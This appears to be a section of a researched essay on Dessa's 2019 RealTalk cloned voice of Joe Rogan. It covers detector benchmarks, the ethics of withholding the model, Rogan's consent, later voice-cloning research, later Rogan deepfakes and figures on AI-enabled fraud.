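Detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 do poorly on newer fakes. In Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, a test by a company that evaluates voice AI, four open detectors trained on the same data as Dessa's detector scored between 48% and 63% on a collection meant to reflect current fakes, and one of them labelled every clip fake. Commercial detectors from Resemble AI and Aurigin AI scored about 98% and 97%. Podonos has also worked with Resemble AI on evaluating its speech software, so the ranking warrants some caution. In later rounds, 13 of 28 systems exceeded 95%, and an open detector also reached the level Podonos considers good enough for practical use, so the old training data seems to be a bigger problem than open code.

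Singh and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Müller and colleagues, in which detectors with 99% accuracy on the ASVspoof benchmark had equal error rates above 50% on outside recordings. The equal error rate is a detector's error rate when it is set to accept fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech, and guessing gives 50%. Singh and colleagues' paper is partly about a detector from their company, UncovAI, but this finding comes from other researchers.

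They attribute the problem to detectors learning the traces that older vocoders such as WaveNet leave in the sound, while many newer systems generate speech by other methods. RealTalk used a modified WaveNet, so a detector from 2019 might have caught the Rogan voice more easily than it would catch a clone from 2026, though this is a guess without Dessa's RealTalk score.

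## Whether Dessa was right to show the voice and withhold the system

In its May announcement, which HotHardware quoted, Dessa said it thought technology like RealTalk was inevitable, though it admitted that it didn't have all the answers about building it ethically. It hoped that showing the voice would get people talking about speech synthesis. Futurism reported a similar comment from Alex Krizhevsky. He said the singularity, a hypothetical moment when machine intelligence rapidly surpasses human intelligence, might be 40 or 100 years away, but speech synthesis "is soon going to be a reality everywhere".

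The announcement listed ways to misuse a cloned voice. A caller could pose as a relative to get money or personal information, an impostor could get into a secure building, and a fake recording of a politician could sway an election. Vice also mentions harassment. Dessa named benefits too, including automatic dubbing into any language, better speech devices for people with conditions such as ALS, more natural voice assistants, and a workout app with a personalized pep talk from Arnold Schwarzenegger.

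Gizmodo doubted that these benefits outweighed the dangers of letting anyone mimic anyone else. That is a fair worry about voice cloning in general, but if the technology was coming anyway, most of its benefits and harms would arrive with or without RealTalk. Dessa's choice therefore has to be judged on the difference it made by releasing the video and withholding the system.

### The comparison with GPT-2

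Earlier in 2019, OpenAI had announced that it would release its text generator GPT-2 in stages because of the risk of misuse. In its November article, Dessa expected readers to see its secrecy as a rehash of that decision, but replied that tools for synthetic audio and video were "a lot more dangerous". It argued that to spread disinformation with GPT-2, a person would need to set up many fake news websites and attract readers to them. With RealTalk, someone could scam individuals or disrupt democracy, Dessa wrote, "and it wouldn't be that hard".

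This argument works better for telephone fraud than for elections. A phone scammer needs to reach only one person. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, point out that phone scams already had established routines that a cloned voice could fit into, and that American callers could easily fake their number. But a forged recording of a politician has to reach many voters, which is the same obstacle that Dessa thought made GPT-2 less dangerous.

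RealTalk was also poorly suited to the family scam on Dessa's list. The engineers used eight hours of clean speech to copy Rogan. Podcasters and politicians have published that much, but few ordinary people have. In its 2019 form, the system would have been most useful for imitating public figures, and such fakes usually have to reach an audience to work. Company executives fall in between, since they may give many interviews and a fraudster needs to fool only one employee. In September 2019, Axios reported that fraudsters had recently used deepfake audio in a $240,000 scam on a CEO. Dessa hadn't released RealTalk, so they presumably used another tool.

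### What withholding could protect

Ovadya and Whittlestone divide the dangers of publishing research into three kinds. A product hazard is software that someone can use for harm immediately, even without technical skill. A data hazard is material such as code, trained models or training data that helps people with some skill cause harm. An attention hazard is publicity that gives people a harmful idea they might not otherwise have had.

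Dessa's trained Rogan model would have been a hazard with a simple text box attached, because anyone could have typed a sentence and generated it in Rogan's voice. The public lost little when Dessa prevented this by keeping the model private, and that is the easiest part of its decision to defend.

Keeping the code private gave much less protection. Google had published the design of Tacotron 2, and Rayhane Mama's open-source version was free to download. A skilled forger could have started from that code and prepared new recordings, though without any improvements Dessa had made or its cleaned and transcribed clips.

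The video and the list of misuses were an attention hazard. Dessa withheld its tools but published ideas for harmful uses, which Ovadya and Whittlestone suggest researchers might also hold back. In Dessa's defense, they also note that public concern may be needed before platforms invest in detecting cloned voices or telephone companies make numbers harder to fake. The ideas were hardly new by May 2019 either, as Charlie Warzel's trick on his mother had shown. The warning probably reached far more potential victims than scammers who had never thought of such uses.

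Secrecy also prevented anyone outside Dessa from checking its claims. Ovadya and Whittlestone warn that restricting research can cause confusion or even panic by making an advance look more threatening than it is. They also describe options between full release and none, such as giving access to approved applicants or waiting until someone else has replicated the work. Dessa could have invited a few independent researchers to its office to type sentences into RealTalk. They could have tested the "text only" claim and heard the failures as well as the successes, without receiving a copy of the model. Neither the press coverage nor Dessa's November article mentions any such arrangement.

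Dessa's position also hardened. In May, HotHardware understood that the company was keeping its work private for the moment and would wait to see how the discussion developed. By November, Dessa said that it would not share the model, code or data, and gave no conditions for reconsidering.

### Rogan's consent

Dessa apparently didn't ask Rogan before copying his voice. TheTVDB's description of the New York Times documentary says he "unwittingly provided the inspiration" for the project, and no report mentions an agreement.

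Rogan was good-humored about it afterward. In a tweet on 17 May, reproduced by Maxim, he said that this "could become a real problem" and that he was "flattered and honored that they chose my voice as an example" of how much trouble everyone was in. He was more resigned in his Instagram post about how much of his speech was already online.

Neither message amounts to permission. If Dessa had asked beforehand, Rogan could have refused, read the script, or agreed to only one video. By the time he responded, the voice was on YouTube and in the news. A complaint couldn't have undone that and would probably have brought the clips more attention, so he may have been making the best of something he had no chance to prevent.

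In Dessa's defense, comedians imitate celebrities without asking, and Dessa labeled its video as a fake. But an impressionist can't leave behind a system that produces unlimited new sentences in the celebrity's voice. More importantly, asking Rogan first wouldn't have weakened the warning, because listeners would have found the voice just as startling if he had agreed. If he had said no, Dessa could have approached another well-known podcaster.

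Asking for consent already had a precedent in 2019. Lyrebird required its users to speak particular phrases, which made it harder to clone someone from recordings found online. The later cases in *All Synthetic, All the Time* show why consent matters to the people involved. James Earl Jones signed a deal in 2022 that let Disney recreate his Darth Vader voice, and the deal is cited there with no mention of controversy. A documentary's synthetic voice of the late chef Anthony Bourdain caused an outcry when his widow revealed that she had not given permission.

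### The November video

The consent problem grew when Dessa combined the voice with synthetic video. Soon after the May release, New York Times reporter David Barstow emailed the company to ask whether it had considered combining synthetic audio and video, and it had. The project became the subject of "Fake Believe", a November documentary episode of the Times's television series *The Weekly*.

The engineers reused the RealTalk model for the sound. They filmed an actor named Paul, whose build resembled Rogan's, for the picture and replaced his face using FaceSwap, an already widely known technique. Paul had to match his lips to the synthetic speech while moving and blinking like someone in conversation. Dessa found this the hardest part. When its actors first managed the lip movements, they stared at one spot without blinking.

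According to Maxim, the voice first introduces itself as "Joe Fauxgan", an artificial intelligence created by Dessa. About 27 seconds in, the fake Rogan appears and announces that his podcast will end on 24 December, exactly ten years after the first episode. This script is riskier than the one about chimpanzee hockey because it is believable, gives a date and concerns Rogan's livelihood. Anyone who cut off the introduction would have had a plausible false news story. Maxim found no public reaction from Rogan to this video, and his friendly tweet in May can't count as approval because he posted it before the video existed.

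In its article, Dessa discusses the risk to its own reputation, including the fear that its engineers would look like "evil geniuses" if the Times left out their intentions, but not the risk to Rogan. It also explained that it worked quickly to be first and to control the message. There is some tension in racing to build something in order to warn people about it, though FaceSwap was already public and the video probably gave forgers little new ability.

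### Warning or publicity

In October 2022, Ars Technica called the 2019 Rogan voice a "PR stunt". Vice had made the same criticism more gently at the time, noting that more startups were creating fake personas and also stressing how dangerous they could be. Dessa did gain from the attention, and its free detector brought users to its platform.

On 7 February 2020, less than nine months after the launch, the American payments company Square announced that it had bought Dessa. Square (2020) mainly wanted the team's general machine learning skills for areas such as customer engagement and risk management. It also said that many people knew Dessa for its work on deepfake detection, that deepfakes were a growing fraud threat, and that having a team with experience in the field was "both timely and smart". The statement doesn't mention Rogan, but his synthetic voice had made Dessa famous for deepfakes,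 so it probably added to the company's appeal, even if banks and payments were closer to Square's business.

Dessa's commercial motive doesn't show that its warning was insincere. A public warning needs publicity to work, and a company can want both to inform people and to promote itself. The motive is a better reason to distrust particular claims, such as the untested boast that the voice was the most human-like yet, than to dismiss the whole demonstration.

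### A few seconds of audio

In May 2019, Dessa expected lifelike cloning from a few seconds of audio "in the next few years (or even sooner)". Fifteen months earlier, Arık, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu had already published methods that could work from a single short recording, in *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (2018). With one sample, the clones were far from lifelike. Listeners rated their naturalness between 2.27 and 2.93 out of 5, depending on the method, against 4.66 for real speech.

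Google's researchers did much better that June. In *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell 18,000 speakers apart. It learned to reduce about five seconds of anyone's speech to 256 numbers describing the voice. A version of Tacotron 2 then used those numbers to read new text in that voice. On one collection of recordings, clones of unfamiliar speakers scored 4.20 out of 5 for naturalness, close to the 4.49 of real speech. They scored only 3.28 for similarity to the target speaker, compared with 4.67 for two real recordings of the same person. The researchers thought the clones lost some of each speaker's rhythm and intonation.

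So Dessa was really predicting an improvement in quality. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023) introduced Microsoft's VALL-E, which brought that improvement much closer. VALL-E replaced the spectrogram with a sequence of codes, which it predicted much as a language model predicts words, and it needed three seconds of the target's speech. *VALL-E 2* (2024) described its successor, the first system of this kind to reach human parity. That was in June 2024, five years after Dessa's forecast, which reasonably fits "a few years" but not "even sooner".

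Anyone can now download such tools. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) presents openly licensed models that clone a voice from three seconds of audio. The models learned general patterns of speech from more than 5 million hours of recordings in ten languages, so the short sample only has to supply what is particular to one speaker.

Three seconds is a minimum, and more audio can still help. *Alania-2* (2026), a November 2026 paper on a Turkish system, reports that a computed measure of likeness rose from 0.56 with five seconds of audio to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. The system accepts 3 to 30 seconds, with at least 20 recommended. Moderate background noise made the model skip 29 to 49% of the words. Still, half a minute of clean speech is easy to find for anyone who posts videos of themselves, so most private people no longer have the protection that RealTalk's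 eight-hour requirement would have given them.

### More fake Rogans

Keeping RealTalk private didn't stop others from copying Rogan's voice. In October 2022, the Dubai company Play.ht published a 19-minute fake interview between him and Steve Jobs to promote its voice generator, Peregrine. *Synthetic Steve Jobs Interviewed by Deepfake Joe Rogan for AI-Powered Podcast* (2022) notes that the recording was later removed. Ars Technica said it was unclear whether a company could legally use the two men's voices this way, particularly to advertise a product.

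The fakes became less innocent in 2023. A TikTok video appeared to show Rogan and his guest Andrew Huberman promoting a coffee for men that supposedly boosted libido, according to The New York Times' *Making Deepfakes Gets Cheaper and Easier Thanks to A.I* (2023). TikTok removed the video for breaking its rules on harmful misinformation, according to Musto's *TikTok takes down video ad of suspected Joe Rogan deepfake* (2023). That spring, a fan's "Joe Rogan AI Experience" offered whole fictional episodes, which carried disclaimers, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Joe Rogan Podcast Sparks Deepfake Concerns* (2023). Rogan sounded less amused than in 2019. "This is going to get very slippery, kids," he tweeted, according to InsideHook.

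By November 2023, the fact-checking site PolitiFact was debunking a fake Rogan who described a child abduction at Disneyland. Abels (2024), in *Clips of Joe Rogan talking about sea monsters*, called Rogan a "frequent target" and found dozens of similar clips on TikTok. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at UC Berkeley, told her that the mouth movements in one of them didn't match the sound. He said people often use background music, which this clip also had, to confuse detectors.

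None of these reports connects the later fakes to RealTalk. If withholding the system delayed convincing public fakes of Rogan, the delay was probably no longer than the three and a half years between Dessa's video and Play.ht's podcast, and other tools would have needed time to improve anyway. The video may also have given some of these imitators the idea, though Rogan's fame and thousands of hours of published speech were good reasons to choose him even without it.

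### Fraud and the limits of a warning

The Verge suggested in 2019 that fears of deepfakes could be overblown. Fraud figures now allow a partial check. The FBI counted AI-related scams separately for the first time in its report for 2025, which lists 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). That is about 4% of the nearly $21 billion that victims lost to all cyber-enabled crime. Older adults lost $352 million of the $893 million, AARP reports.

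Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of that money, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. "Distress scams", in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in an emergency, cost victims just over $5 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI*. Dessa was right that criminals would use the technology this way, but the recorded losses are so far small compared with those from other AI-assisted fraud. True losses are probably higher, because many victims never report a scam or never learn that the voice was synthetic. The figures also can't show whether warnings like Dessa's prevented any losses, since nobody knows how many people would have paid without them.

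Rogan's own experience suggests that a warning has limits. Few people have had more reason to think about synthetic voices, yet he fell for an AI-generated motivational video in the voice of the fighter Khabib Nurmagomedov, according to Heavy's *Joe Rogan Falls for AI-Generated Khabib Nurmagomedov Video*. In 2025 he also fell for a fake video of Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota. He explained that he believed Walz was "capable of doing something that dumb", according to AlterNet's *'Total moron': Joe Rogan ripped over bizarre explanation*. Rogan knew that such fakes existed, but the video fitted what he already thought of Walz, so he had little reason to check it.
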